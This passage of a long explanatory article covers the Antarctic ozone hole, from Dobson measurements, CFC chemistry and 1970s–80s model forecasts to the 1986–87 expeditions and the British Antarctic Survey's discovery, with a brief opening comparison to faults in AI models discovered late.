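# The late discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, its slow recovery, and the comparison with AI

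## What are the ozone layer, CFCs and the ozone hole?

The Antarctic ozone hole is a large region of the stratosphere over and around Antarctica that loses much of its ozone every southern spring and regains it by early summer. Chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals cause the loss. Scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported the hole in May 1985, after it had been growing for years. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible. The hole still forms every year because those chemicals stay in the air for decades.

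People noticed the damage to the ozone layer late and could not quickly undo it. This makes it comparable to AI models, which can also be widely used before anyone finds out what is wrong with them.

### Ozone and how to measure it

Ozone is a colourless gas whose molecules have three oxygen atoms. Near the ground it is a pollutant that cracks rubber and damages plants and lungs. But according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, about 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 km up. There it absorbs ultraviolet-B, a harmful part of sunlight. More of that radiation at the surface causes more skin cancer and cataracts, weakens people's immune systems, and harms crops and ecosystems.

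Total column ozone is all the ozone in a vertical column of air above a point on the ground. It is usually measured in Dobson units (DU). NASA defines 1 DU as the amount of ozone that would form a pure layer 0.01 mm thick at 0 °C and ordinary sea-level pressure. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) gives 300 DU, equivalent to a layer about 3 mm thick, as typical for the middle latitudes, with higher values possible towards the poles and lower ones in the tropics. Over Antarctica in spring, the figure was about 350 DU (3.5 mm) in the early 1970s. According to NOAA's *How severe is the depletion of the Antarctic ozone layer?*, the lowest values there have averaged near 120 DU (1.2 mm) in recent decades.

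Ground stations measure the thickness of the ozone layer indirectly, using sunlight. Ozone absorbs some ultraviolet wavelengths much more than others, and the more ozone the light passes through, the weaker those wavelengths are when they reach the ground. In 1921 Charles Fabry and Henri Buisson used this to estimate the layer's thickness by comparing readings of a single wavelength taken with the Sun at different heights in the sky. They could allow for scattering by air molecules but could not correct for haze and dust. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dobson, Gordon Miller Bourne*, Gordon Dobson and Douglas Harrison avoided most of this problem by measuring two nearby wavelengths and assuming that haze dims both equally.

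For one wavelength λ, NOAA gives the relation in its simplest form as

$$\log I(\lambda) = \log I_0(\lambda) - \mu X\alpha(\lambda) - m\beta(\lambda) - \sec Z\,\delta(\lambda)$$

Here I is the intensity of the light at the ground, I₀ its intensity outside the atmosphere, and X total column ozone. The coefficients α, β and δ stand for absorption by ozone, scattering by air molecules and the effect of haze. The factors μ, m and sec Z allow for the longer, slanting path that light takes when the Sun is low. Write the equation once for a wavelength that ozone absorbs strongly and once, with primes, for a neighbour that it absorbs weakly. Subtract one from the other and the haze terms nearly cancel. Solving for ozone then gives

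$$X = \frac{\log(I_0/I_0') - \log(I/I') - m(\beta-\beta')}{\mu(\alpha-\alpha')}$$

The observer gets the ratio I/I′ from the instrument and calculates μ and m from the Sun's position. The other values come from calibration and laboratory data. The light must come from the Sun or the Moon, according to NOAA's *The Dobson Spectrophotometer*. An Antarctic station therefore collects little data during the dark months, and its useful readings start when the Sun returns.

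Dobson's first instruments, in the 1920s, recorded the spectrum on photographic plates. In the 1930s, according to the NOAA history, he developed a more precise device, now called the Dobson spectrophotometer, and a global network of them grew up after 1957. A researcher who spent the winter of 2025 at the South Pole was still using a Dobson instrument, along with balloons, to measure ozone, according to CIRES in *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026).

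### CFCs and the 1974 hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The American company DuPont launched them in the early 1930s under the trade name Freon, to replace refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive and sometimes fatally toxic. According to Visionlearning, a science-teaching site, Freon had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, and annual sales of aerosol cans with CFC propellant had reached 2.3 billion by 1968. Manufacturers also used CFCs as solvents and to blow plastic foam. Much of their appeal was that they hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to have in a kitchen but also means that they do not break down when they leak out.

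In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the leaked gas would go. The amounts of the two main CFCs in the lower atmosphere roughly matched the total that industry had produced, which suggested that nothing was removing them quickly. Molina and Rowland considered what could remove them. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the few measurements at sea gave no sign that the ocean was absorbing them. They also react negligibly with hydroxyl, a radical that removes methane from the air. Sunlight near the ground does not break them down because they are transparent to wavelengths longer than about 290 nanometres, and the ozone layer and the oxygen above block nearly all the shorter ones.

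That left the stratosphere. CFC molecules that drift above about 20 km meet ultraviolet light of 175 to 220 nanometres, which does have the energy to split off a chlorine atom. By Molina and Rowland's calculation the destruction peaked at 25 to 35 km, where ozone is plentiful. The free chlorine then goes through a two-step cycle:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with one of the free oxygen atoms that sunlight steadily produces at these heights, forming ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine atom. The net reaction is O + O₃ → 2 O₂. Chlorine is a catalyst, so it speeds up the loss of ozone without being used up and can repeat the cycle. According to a Columbia University lecture, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

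The cycle eventually stops. A chlorine atom may react with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not harm ozone until a hydroxyl radical releases the chlorine again. Over time, these compounds sink to the lower atmosphere, where rain removes most of them. While the cycle runs, its speed usually depends on the reaction between chlorine monoxide and free oxygen atoms, because these atoms are far scarcer than ozone.

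Molina and Rowland knew the speed of vertical mixing only roughly, and the strength of the relevant ultraviolet light at 30 km only to within a factor of two or three. They therefore gave a wide range, 40 to 150 years, for how long CFCs last in the air. Their calculation also left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which chemists then knew almost nothing about and which later proved decisive over Antarctica.

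In the early 1970s, the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production at the rates of the time. If emissions stay constant, the amount in the air rises until yearly losses equal yearly emissions. For a gas that lasts 40 to 150 years, that happens when the air holds 40 to 150 years' worth of production. Molina and Rowland therefore expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times their early-1970s level even if production stayed constant, and it was growing fast.

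They also predicted that any effect on ozone would keep getting worse for a while after it was first observed, because CFCs take time to drift up to the heights where sunlight destroys them. Recovery might then take about as long as the gases last, even if emissions fell. All of this was a prediction based on laboratory reaction rates and a one-dimensional model of the atmosphere, not on any observed loss of ozone. Later treaties cover CFCs together with other chlorine and bromine compounds, under the name ozone-depleting substances (ODS).

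### The ozone hole and its season

The ozone "hole" is a region of very low ozone. For *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone*, NASA defines it as the area south of 40°S where total column ozone is below 220 DU. NASA chose that number because no lower value was recorded over Antarctica before 1979, and because direct measurements there link lower values to chlorine and bromine. A fall from 350 to 230 DU would remove about a third of the ozone but still not count as a hole, so serious ozone loss can begin before a hole appears under this definition.

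The ozone loss at some altitudes is more drastic than the column totals suggest. On 10 October 2020, balloon instruments over the South Pole found essentially no ozone between 14 and 20 km. From 1967 to 1971, the ozone layer's October peak was within that range, at about 16 km. In an October with severe depletion, most of the remaining ozone is above and below this range.

The ozone hole follows a yearly cycle. During the polar night, the stratosphere over Antarctica becomes extremely cold, and a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex cuts it off from the ozone-rich air further north. Clouds that form in the cold help to turn chlorine into reactive forms. Ozone destruction requires sunlight, so the hole starts to grow in August, as the Sun returns. The hole is largest between mid-September and early October, and ozone losses are deepest in early October. From mid-October, the lower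 stratosphere warms and the most destructive reactions subside. The vortex usually breaks up in late November or early December, which lets in air from lower latitudes, and the hole has normally gone by mid-December.

Weather shifts these dates and changes the size of the hole, sometimes by a lot. In 2025 the fastest depletion came at the start of September, much earlier than in previous years, according to WMO (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reported that the hole closed on 1 December and was the fifth smallest since 1992. A year later an unusually strong vortex produced a hole with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, the seventh largest since 1979 according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The amount of chlorine cannot have changed much in twelve months, so a single year's hole is poor evidence about recovery.

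### Dates, 1957 to 2026

Most of these dates come from the list of milestones that NOAA published with the international ozone assessment of 2022.

- **1957:** The International Geophysical Year starts a worldwide network of ground stations for ozone, and British monitoring in Antarctica begins.
- **1970:** The Backscatter Ultraviolet instrument, an early ozone sensor, goes into orbit.
- **1973:** Scientists make the first surface observations of CFCs.
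- **1974:** Molina and Rowland publish the CFC hypothesis.
- **1975:** WMO issues a statement on human modification of the ozone layer.
- **1978:** The continuous global satellite record begins, with NASA's Nimbus-7.
- **1985:** Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty; in May the British Antarctic Survey reports the Antarctic loss.
- **1987:** Governments agree the Montreal Protocol on 16 September; world emissions of ODS peak.
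- **1995:** Paul Crutzen, Molina and Rowland receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- **1998:** Chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere peak.
- **2009:** The Montreal Protocol reaches universal ratification.
- **2010:** Permitted production of CFCs and halons (bromine compounds) ends, with very small exemptions.
- **2014:** An international assessment reports clear evidence that ozone in the upper stratosphere has increased.
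- **2025:** The hole is the fifth smallest since 1992.
- **2026:** The hole is the seventh largest by area in 48 years, though less deep than other large ones, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026).

### The delay in noticing and the delay in undoing

The detection lag is the time between when a harm becomes measurable and when people recognise it. For the ozone hole, its length depends on the starting point. Computer simulations place the beginning of Antarctic depletion in the early 1960s, when the loss was still too small to stand out in the readings. At Halley, a British station at 76°S, the October decline first became apparent in the early 1970s, according to NOAA; the Australian Antarctic Program dates the steady spring decline from the mid-1970s. Ozone values first fell below the 220 DU threshold in the early 1980s. The detection lag was ten years or more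 if counted from the Halley decline, but only a few years if counted from the first values below the threshold. The longer figure is partly due to hindsight, since a decline that is plain on a finished graph can look like ordinary scatter when only the first few points are available.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol only two years after scientists reported the ozone loss, which is fast for a treaty, but undoing the damage takes far longer. The 2022 assessment, as summarised by WMO, estimated that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of the 2070s. Either date is at least eighty years after the discovery.

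The late discovery and the slow recovery have different causes. How soon anyone recognised the loss depended on instruments, staffing and expectations, and people could have done better on all three. How long a CFC molecule stays in the air depends on chemistry and on slow mixing between layers of the atmosphere, and vigilance cannot change that. But each further year of heavy emissions before governments acted prolonged the recovery by adding to the chlorine that the atmosphere then had to clear.

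## Why did nobody expect large losses over Antarctica?

Before 1985, atmospheric scientists expected CFCs to destroy ozone slowly, high in the stratosphere and all over the world. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the consensus was that the loss would appear first near 40 km, where ozone varies little from natural causes. Only a small part of the ozone layer lies that high, so the global average of total column ozone would fall by about 1% a decade. Natural swings are much larger, and few instruments hold their calibration to within 1% for ten years. Scientists therefore did not expect to see a change in the column for a decade or longer. Yet October ozone at Halley was already about 30% lower in 1980–1984 than in 1957–1973.

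### Forecasts from 1974 to 1984

Most forecasts came from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculate only how conditions change with height. Modellers put in a constant rate of CFC emissions and ran the calculation until ozone stopped changing, more than a century in the future. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* compared such runs from six research groups for an international assessment, using the reaction rates recommended in 1985. With emissions held at their 1980 level, ozone near 40 km fell by more than half, but the total amount in the column fell by only 5 to 9%.

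Most of the ozone loss over Antarctica was at or below 20 km, where the models had predicted little or no loss. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for example, ran a model with about six times the chlorine of 1980 and more methane and nitrous oxide. In the simulation, ozone fell by 69% at 40 km and by 11% at 30 km, but rose by 4% at 20 km, partly because thinner ozone above lets through more ultraviolet light, which makes new ozone below.

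Some modellers expected the poles to lose more ozone than the tropics. In two-dimensional models, which include latitude as well as height, ozone-depleted air sank in winter from altitudes of 35 to 40 km into the polar lower stratosphere. Raising chlorine in one such model to about three times its 1980 level cut total ozone at 85°S by 11 to 15%, depending on the season. That loss was large by the standards of the time but far smaller than the loss already happening there, and it depended on ozone destruction high up rather than in the polar air itself.

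Official estimates of eventual global ozone loss rose and then fell. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put the loss at 7.5% in 1976. Its successor raised the estimate to 16.5% in 1979 and expected half of that loss within 30 years (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). A British government report from about the same time called the significance of such estimates doubtful. The Academy's third report lowered the estimate to 5 to 9% in March 1982, and its fourth lowered it to 2 to 4% in February 1984.

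The Livermore group repeated the same calculation almost every year, assuming constant CFC emissions at the 1974 rate, so changes in its results show the effect of revisions to the chemistry. The predicted ozone loss was 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985. Johnston and colleagues trace most of the changes to revised reaction rates for hydroxyl and related radicals. Hydroxyl frees ozone-destroying chlorine from hydrogen chloride, but it also turns nitrogen dioxide, which can destroy ozone too, into nitric acid. More hydroxyl in the model therefore meant more damage from CFCs but less from the nitrogen oxides in aircraft exhaust. As a result, the forecast for a large fleet of stratospheric aircraft moved the opposite way, from a 10% loss in 1974 to a 4% gain in 1978 and back to a 7% loss in 1981.

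In the models, other gases could cancel the ozone loss. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. When the modellers combined a large rise in chlorine with doubled carbon dioxide and methane, the change in total column ozone ranged from a loss of about 5% to a gain of 0.2%. Ozone at 40 km still fell by 35 to 55% in those runs, so the total could stay almost the same while the distribution of ozone by height changed greatly.

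The falling estimates made it harder to argue that CFCs needed urgent limits. The United States had banned them as aerosol propellants in 1978, when estimates were higher. In March 1985, a year after the report that estimated a 2 to 4% loss, governments adopted the Vienna Convention but could not agree on worldwide controls. The timing is consistent with a loss of urgency, but doesn't prove that the lower estimates caused the failure. *The Hole Story* (1992), a critical article in the American opinion magazine *Reason*, later presented the changing estimates as wild fluctuations and added that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase.

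### The chemistry that the modellers left out

In the lower stratosphere, most of the chlorine released from CFCs is stored in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), two "reservoir" compounds that do not attack ozone. In the models, reactions between gases freed this chlorine only slowly. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described in 1974 also needs free oxygen atoms, and the low spring Sun over Antarctica produces too few of them. A large Antarctic loss therefore required both a fast way to free the chlorine and a cycle that works without free oxygen atoms.

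Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986), in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, suggested that chlorine is freed when the compounds that store it in inactive form react on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds. These thin clouds of frozen nitric acid and water appear below about 195 K (−78 °C) and form unusually often in the Antarctic lower stratosphere. Balloon data showed that the ozone loss was largely between 10 and 20 km and took place from August to October, and the team calculated that known reactions between gases could not produce it.

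The sequence runs from midwinter to spring. In the equations, (g) marks a gas, (s) marks a substance on or in a cloud particle, and hν stands for sunlight. M is any other molecule that takes part in a collision without changing.

1. **Cloud reaction in the polar night.** HCl dissolves into the ice and moves about easily there. When chlorine nitrate strikes the surface, the two react: ClONO₂(g) + HCl(s) → Cl₂(g) + HNO₃(s). The chlorine gas escapes, but the nitric acid stays in the particle. Water ice can also react with chlorine nitrate and release chlorine as HOCl.
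2. **Removal of nitrogen.** The largest particles fall at about 2 km a week and carry nitric acid down with them. Otherwise sunlight would turn some of it back into nitrogen dioxide, which locks chlorine up again: ClO + NO₂ + M → ClONO₂ + M.
3. **Sunrise.** Even weak sunlight splits the chlorine gas: Cl₂ + hν → 2 Cl.
4. **Attack on ozone.** Both atoms go through the first step of the 1974 cycle: 2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
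5. **Pairing.** Two chlorine monoxide molecules join to form a dimer: ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M.
6. **Release.** Sunlight breaks the dimer, Cl₂O₂ + hν → Cl + ClOO, and the fragment then falls apart, ClOO + M → Cl + O₂ + M.

Steps 4 to 6 turn two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen and return both chlorine atoms, without needing free oxygen atoms. Mario Molina and Luisa Molina drew attention to this dimer cycle in 1987. Other chemists proposed a related cycle in which bromine monoxide replaces one of the two ClO molecules.

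Whether the cloud reaction matters depends on its speed. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a review from soon after the 1987 aircraft campaign, estimate the time it takes as

$$t \approx \frac{1}{E\,v\,g}$$

Here E is the fraction of light that the cloud removes per centimetre, a measure of the cloud's surface area. The speed of the gas molecules is v, about 10⁴ cm per second, and g is the fraction of collisions that end in a reaction. For a thin cloud, E is about 10⁻⁸ per centimetre. Earlier laboratory studies of such surface reactions had found g between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which gives times from four months to thirty years. In 1987, chemists measured g for chlorine nitrate on cold ice containing HCl and found it was at least 0.05. At that value the time is about two days or less, so a few weeks of cloud are more than enough.

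### Steep growth and then saturation

Chlorine in the stratosphere had probably doubled in about 15 years, which by itself could not account for a halving of ozone if loss rose in proportion to chlorine. But the slowest step of the dimer cycle needs two ClO molecules to meet. With k as the rate constant of that step, ozone loss from the cycle follows

$$\frac{d[\mathrm{O_3}]}{dt} \approx -2k[\mathrm{M}][\mathrm{ClO}]^2$$

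so twice as much ClO destroys ozone four times as fast.

The amount of ClO can itself jump once chlorine passes a threshold. Suppose one HCl molecule reacts with one chlorine nitrate molecule on a cloud. The two chlorine atoms become two ClO, which can capture two molecules of nitrogen dioxide and form two chlorine nitrate. Each HCl therefore uses up two NO₂. Steven Wofsy and his colleagues concluded that reactive chlorine would build up quickly if, before the clouds formed,

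$$[\mathrm{HCl}] > 0.5\,[\mathrm{NO}_x]$$

where NOₓ is the total of nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide, NO₃ and twice the N₂O₅. Below the threshold, enough nitrogen dioxide remains to lock the chlorine up again. Above it, the nitrogen runs out first and the ClO stays free. Wofsy's group suggested that Antarctic air crossed this line in the mid to late 1970s, which would explain why a smooth rise in chlorine produced a sudden fall in ozone. At the time of the review the explanation was only qualitative, since no one had yet modelled the full twenty years of Antarctic ozone with it.

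The growth has a limit because chlorine can destroy only the ozone present. By October 1987, ozone concentrations between about 15 and 20 km had fallen by more than 95% since August. More chlorine could destroy that layer's ozone earlier in the season or spread the loss to nearby altitudes, but it could remove hardly any more ozone from the layer.

### Three explanations, 1985 to 1987

When the British team reported the loss, it blamed chlorine from CFCs. Other scientists proposed causes that had little or nothing to do with CFCs, and the existing measurements could not rule them out. But the proposals implied different things about the air inside the polar vortex.

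| Explanation | Why ozone falls | What the vortex air should contain | What should happen in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Cloud reactions free chlorine, which destroys ozone in sunlight | Much ClO, little HCl, little nitrogen oxide | Loss continues while chlorine stays high |
| Air motion | Air rises in spring instead of sinking and brings up ozone-poor air | More nitrous oxide and CFCs, which are plentiful lower down | Ozone recovers if the circulation returns to normal |
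| Solar cycle | Nitrogen oxides formed high up around the 1979 solar maximum sink and destroy ozone | Much nitrogen oxide | Loss comes and goes with the 11-year cycle |

Air motion was a reasonable explanation for the low ozone, because October ozone over Antarctica depends heavily on when the polar vortex breaks up. Using satellite maps, Bowman (1986), in *Interannual Variability of Total Ozone*, found that the vortex broke up earlier in 1978 and 1979 than in 1980 to 1982, when October ozone was lower. He also found that ozone in the northern spring declined between 1979 and 1983, which suggested a worldwide influence such as the solar cycle. Bowman allowed that changes in circulation might be superimposed on a chemical trend caused by chlorine, or that chemical loss might itself delay the break-up. He wrote that a return of ozone to its former levels would contradict the chemical explanation,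 while persistently low values would support it.

Supporters of the air-motion theory could also point to October temperatures in the Antarctic lower stratosphere, which had fallen by almost 1 K a year near 16 km. Rising air expands and cools, so upward motion would explain both the cold and the missing ozone. But ozone warms the air by absorbing sunlight, so the cold could also be a result of the ozone loss. Several groups calculated that the depletion of 1986 should make October about 4 K colder at the most affected height, which was roughly the observed change. September temperatures were harder to reconcile with the air-motion theory, because they showed little or no trend even though most of the hole develops in that month.

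In *Nimbus 7 SBUV/TOMS Measurements of the Springtime Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Stolarski used satellite data to calculate that the lowest ozone values fell by about 0.6% a day for 40 to 50 days in 1983, mainly in September and fastest after sunlight had returned to most of the polar region. This timing fit a reaction driven by sunlight. But he roughly estimated that chlorine could sustain that rate only if all of it was in reactive form, with almost no interference from nitrogen oxides, and nobody had yet observed such conditions.

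### The 1986 and 1987 expeditions

The National Ozone Expedition looked for that state from the ground at McMurdo, the American station, in the spring of 1986. One instrument detected faint microwave emission from ClO at 278 gigahertz. Higher pressure broadens the emission, so the shape of the signal showed roughly how high the gas was. The researchers found about one part per billion in the lower stratosphere in September, where there is normally little ClO. Others measured chlorine dioxide (OClO) using moonlight and light from the twilight sky, and found levels well above those at mid-latitudes. Its only known source in the stratosphere was the reaction of ClO with bromine monoxide.

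HCl was scarce over McMurdo on 8 September, with a column of 1.56 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre. By 24 October the column had risen to 5.29 × 10¹⁵, as one would expect if chlorine left the reservoir in winter and returned to it in spring. The ratio of HCl to hydrogen fluoride, normally about 4, also fell below 1 in the disturbed air. Both gases come largely from the breakdown of CFCs, but hydrogen fluoride is very unreactive. Moving the air up or down would change the amounts of both, so such a large change in the ratio suggests that chemistry had removed the HCl.

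Nitrogen oxides were low as well, which was evidence against the solar theory. The evidence against the air-motion theory was weaker. Nitrous oxide was also low, and rising air should have increased it, but the air might have sunk earlier in the winter and begun to rise only in spring. To rule that out, scientists had to follow the same region week by week.

They did so in 1987 from Punta Arenas in southern Chile, with two aircraft. A DC-8 carried instruments that measured the air above it, while NASA's ER-2, a high-altitude research plane, flew into the depleted layer. It made 12 flights between 17 August and 22 September. According to *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic*, the pilots flew south at about 18 km to 72°S, descended rapidly to about 13 km, turned north and climbed back to 18 km for the return. On the way south, ClO rose from about 10 parts per trillion near 55°S to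 50 at 60°S.

Deeper in the vortex, chlorine monoxide (ClO) reached about 800 parts per trillion. Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, tracked ClO and ozone over ten of the flights. In late August, ClO inside the vortex was already very high, but only about 15% of the ozone had gone. By late September, 75% of the ozone had gone and ClO had reached 500 times its normal level. When the plane crossed into the disturbed region, ClO rose sharply and ozone fell sharply.

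In August, ClO and ozone tended to rise and fall together. By mid-September they moved in opposite directions, both on small scales and across the edge of the vortex. This change shows that ozone disappeared from air that already contained the chlorine. If the vortex had held air with high ClO and low ozone from the start, the two would have moved in opposite directions in August too.

The ER-2 measurements also provided the missing test of whether rising air had caused the ozone loss. Ozone fell through September, but nitrous oxide and two CFCs stayed roughly constant in air at the same potential temperature, a value that does not change when air rises or sinks without gaining or losing heat. Rising air would have brought more of those three gases from below. Reactive nitrogen compounds totaled 0.5 to 4 parts per billion inside the disturbed region and 8 to 12 outside, whereas the solar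 theory required higher levels inside.

Hartmann and colleagues noted that ClO dropped steeply below the highest flight levels, even where ozone was also declining, and that chemists had not firmly established what sunlight turns the dimer into. Anderson, Brune and Lloyd later analysed the flights in *Kinetics of O3 destruction by ClO and BrO within the Antarctic vortex* and found that the dimer cycle caused more of the loss between 14 and 18.3 km than any other cycle. Bromine monoxide was too scarce for its cycle with ClO to dominate, though the reviewers credited that cycle with 5 to 10% of the loss at flight level. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the Antarctic loss would not have occurred without the release of CFCs. Air motion still mattered because the vortex shut out nitrogen oxides that would have slowed the destruction, and Bowman's point about the vortex's break-up helps to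 explain why one October differs from the next.

### A missing mechanism

More precise rates for the reactions already in the models would not have revealed the hole. Modellers at Livermore had tested the effect of errors in these rates by repeating the high-chlorine calculation with rates chosen at random within their laboratory uncertainties. In the 98 pairs of runs that they kept, the typical loss of column ozone ranged from about 2 to 13.5%. At 20 km, the central result was a 4% gain in ozone, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The calculation was a global average, not a forecast for Antarctica, but a 95% loss near that height is far outside the range that the known uncertainties could produce.

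The modellers had discarded two further pairs of runs with extremely large ozone changes. Those runs also had much less reactive nitrogen than measurements allowed, so they were unrealistic for the average atmosphere that the model represented. The omission looks worse than it was because low nitrogen later turned out to be part of what happens over Antarctica.

The old models contained neither the clouds nor the dimer cycle, so no adjustment to their parameters could have freed the chlorine at the right height. Wrong parameters were also an obstacle, because a modeller who had added the cloud reaction with the collision efficiencies from earlier experiments would have found it too slow to matter.

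Johnston and colleagues knew that the models could be missing reactions, either because data were lacking or because no one had thought of them. They distinguished these omissions from errors in measured reaction rates, which they could quantify. One example was the reaction of chlorine nitrate with HCl, which was very slow between gases but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment. They considered whether it might occur on the droplets of sulphuric acid found throughout the stratosphere, but judged the evidence too weak to include it. Two members of the panel, Susan Solomon and Donald Wuebbles, were among the four scientists who proposed in 1986 that the reaction occurred in polar clouds.

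## How did the British Antarctic Survey find the loss, and could it have been found sooner?

The British Antarctic Survey (BAS) had evidence of the ozone loss on paper in Cambridge for several years before anyone there was convinced by it. Three of its staff published the finding. Joseph Farman ran the survey's physical observations in Antarctica, Brian Gardiner checked the quality of the ozone data, and Jonathan Shanklin, a physics graduate who joined in 1977, wrote the programs that turned raw readings into ozone amounts. They recall the same main steps but differ on some of the dates and on what finally persuaded them.

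### A long record kept for other reasons

A Royal Society expedition set up the base at Halley Bay in 1956 and took some ozone readings that year. Farman said in *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999) that part of the records went missing, so nobody could put those readings on a reliable scale. Regular measurements began in 1957 at Halley and at Argentine Islands, a British station at 65°S later renamed Faraday. They were meant to improve weather forecasts and test theories of how the atmosphere circulates, not to detect a slow change in ozone.

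Farman and his colleague Richard Hamilton later recalculated the readings from 1957 to 1973. *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (Farman, 1977) reported only small long-term trends. The slight declines Farman saw differed between the two stations, and he attributed them to noise.

He also had a reasonable idea of where a real decline would show. Ozone at Halley varied least from year to year around the end of January. It varied most in October and November, because the amount jumps when the polar vortex breaks up, and the date of the break-up is unpredictable. If a loss Δ affects every month equally, it stands out best in the month with the largest value of

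$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the normal year-to-year scatter. With Δ the same all year, that is the quietest month, so Farman looked at January to March. But the rule fails if the loss itself depends on the season, and over Antarctica it was concentrated in spring.

In the early 1980s, before it had found the loss, BAS considered stopping the ozone measurements at Halley to save money, since ozone levels did not seem to be changing.

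### The backlog and the open day

Observers wrote their readings on paper sheets. Converting one reading into an ozone amount with log tables and a slide rule took about ten minutes, Shanklin recalls in an essay for the National Library of Scotland, and observers at a station might take a dozen readings a day. Over Halley's main observing season of seven months, that comes to more than 400 hours of arithmetic a year. BAS did not have the staff for it, so sheets went unprocessed. These sheets started roughly where Farman and Hamilton's recalculation had stopped, so they covered the decade in which ozone began to fall.

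Shanklin supervised the typing of the sheets into a computer and then worked backwards from the most recent year. In *Interview of Jon Shanklin* (Norton, 1999), he described the errors. Observers wrote down the time on the station clock instead of universal time, gave a reading the wrong code, or put 980 where the dial showed 1020. Some mistakes were easy to spot because they gave ozone amounts near zero or 600 DU. Others showed up only when compared with neighbouring readings. If he could explain a bad value by one likely slip, he corrected it, but if the explanation needed three slips, he deleted the reading.

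While he was doing this, BAS planned an open day. The press was reporting that spray cans and exhaust from the supersonic airliner Concorde might destroy the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely and wanted to reassure visitors with a graph comparing recent ozone values with those from a decade or two earlier. Ozone had not changed significantly over the year as a whole, but the spring values were lower.

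Visitors saw a notice reporting no change. Shanklin told Norton that he had wanted to show the decline and that someone instructed him to put up the notice instead. Gardiner remembered the notice too, but Farman did not recall being asked about it.

Shanklin has dated the open day to 1983, but in his essay he places it before a voyage to Antarctica that began in December 1981, and in 1999 he was not sure of the year. If the earlier date is right, he had noticed low spring values more than three years before the team published. Farman said at the time that a single low October proved little. The following October was also low, but Farman still wanted more evidence.

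### Ruling out a faulty instrument

Farman worried mainly that the instrument had drifted. Dobson spectrophotometer number 31 had made all of Halley's readings from the 1972–73 season onwards, according to British Antarctic Survey's *Antarctic Ozone* (2024). In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin took a new instrument, number 123, to Halley and ran it beside the old one for a fortnight. BAS had bought the new instrument mainly so that it could rotate instruments between stations for overhaul. Checking the low readings was a lesser reason, although later accounts often describe it as the purpose of the trip.

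The hut had room for one instrument, so the new one, number 123, stood outside on a piece of cardboard on the snow, at about −12 °C. Its makers had calibrated it at room temperature, and their correction for the cold was wrong. Shanklin worked out a better one by scanning across a known ozone absorption feature in light from the sky. With his correction, the two instruments agreed. Number 123 then replaced the old one, and the spring ozone values kept falling.

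The instruments agreed, so a fault in one of them was unlikely. But an error in a method both used was still possible, and a two-week comparison in summer was little evidence of how either instrument would perform in October.

One possible common error was in the calibration. To calculate ozone, the observer needs the ratio of the two wavelengths' intensities outside the atmosphere, I₀/I₀′. BAS obtained it at the station from a "Langley plot", made on a clear day when ozone was steady. The Dobson equation can be rearranged as

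$$\log\frac{I}{I'} + m(\beta-\beta') = \log\frac{I_0}{I_0'} - \mu X(\alpha-\alpha')$$

As the Sun moves, μ changes, and the left-hand side plotted against μ gives a straight line. Extending the line to μ = 0 gives the constant. If the constant is wrong by ε, the calculated ozone is wrong by

$$\Delta X = \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(\alpha-\alpha')}$$

Since μ gets smaller as the Sun gets higher, a wrong constant would distort ozone readings most at midsummer. It would also distort readings in late February about as much as those in mid-October, because the noon Sun is at the same height in both periods. An error in the constant therefore could not produce a large loss confined to spring.

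An error that changed with the seasons could still have caused the apparent fall in ozone. Staff cleaned the instrument during the winter, for example, and the air outside is colder in spring than in autumn. But the hut was heated to a steady temperature, and monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal shift large enough to explain the fall. Pointing the instrument the wrong way changed the result by only a few Dobson units. The decline also continued even though the observers changed every two years.

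BAS did not calibrate its instruments against the world standard. Sending an instrument away for calibration would have interrupted the record for perhaps two years, and the journey might have altered the instrument. Farman also pointed out that stations calibrated to the same standard share any drift in it, so their trends are not independent. Without the standard, BAS needed several more years of readings to settle each calibration, and its provisional values were less certain. Shanklin thought his might be accurate only to about 10%, but the October fall was much larger than that.

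### The graph that convinced the team

On 2 November 1984, Shanklin gave Farman, Gardiner and the head of their division a three-page draft. It plotted monthly average ozone with fitted straight lines, which showed a clear fall in October and possibly a slight fall in January.

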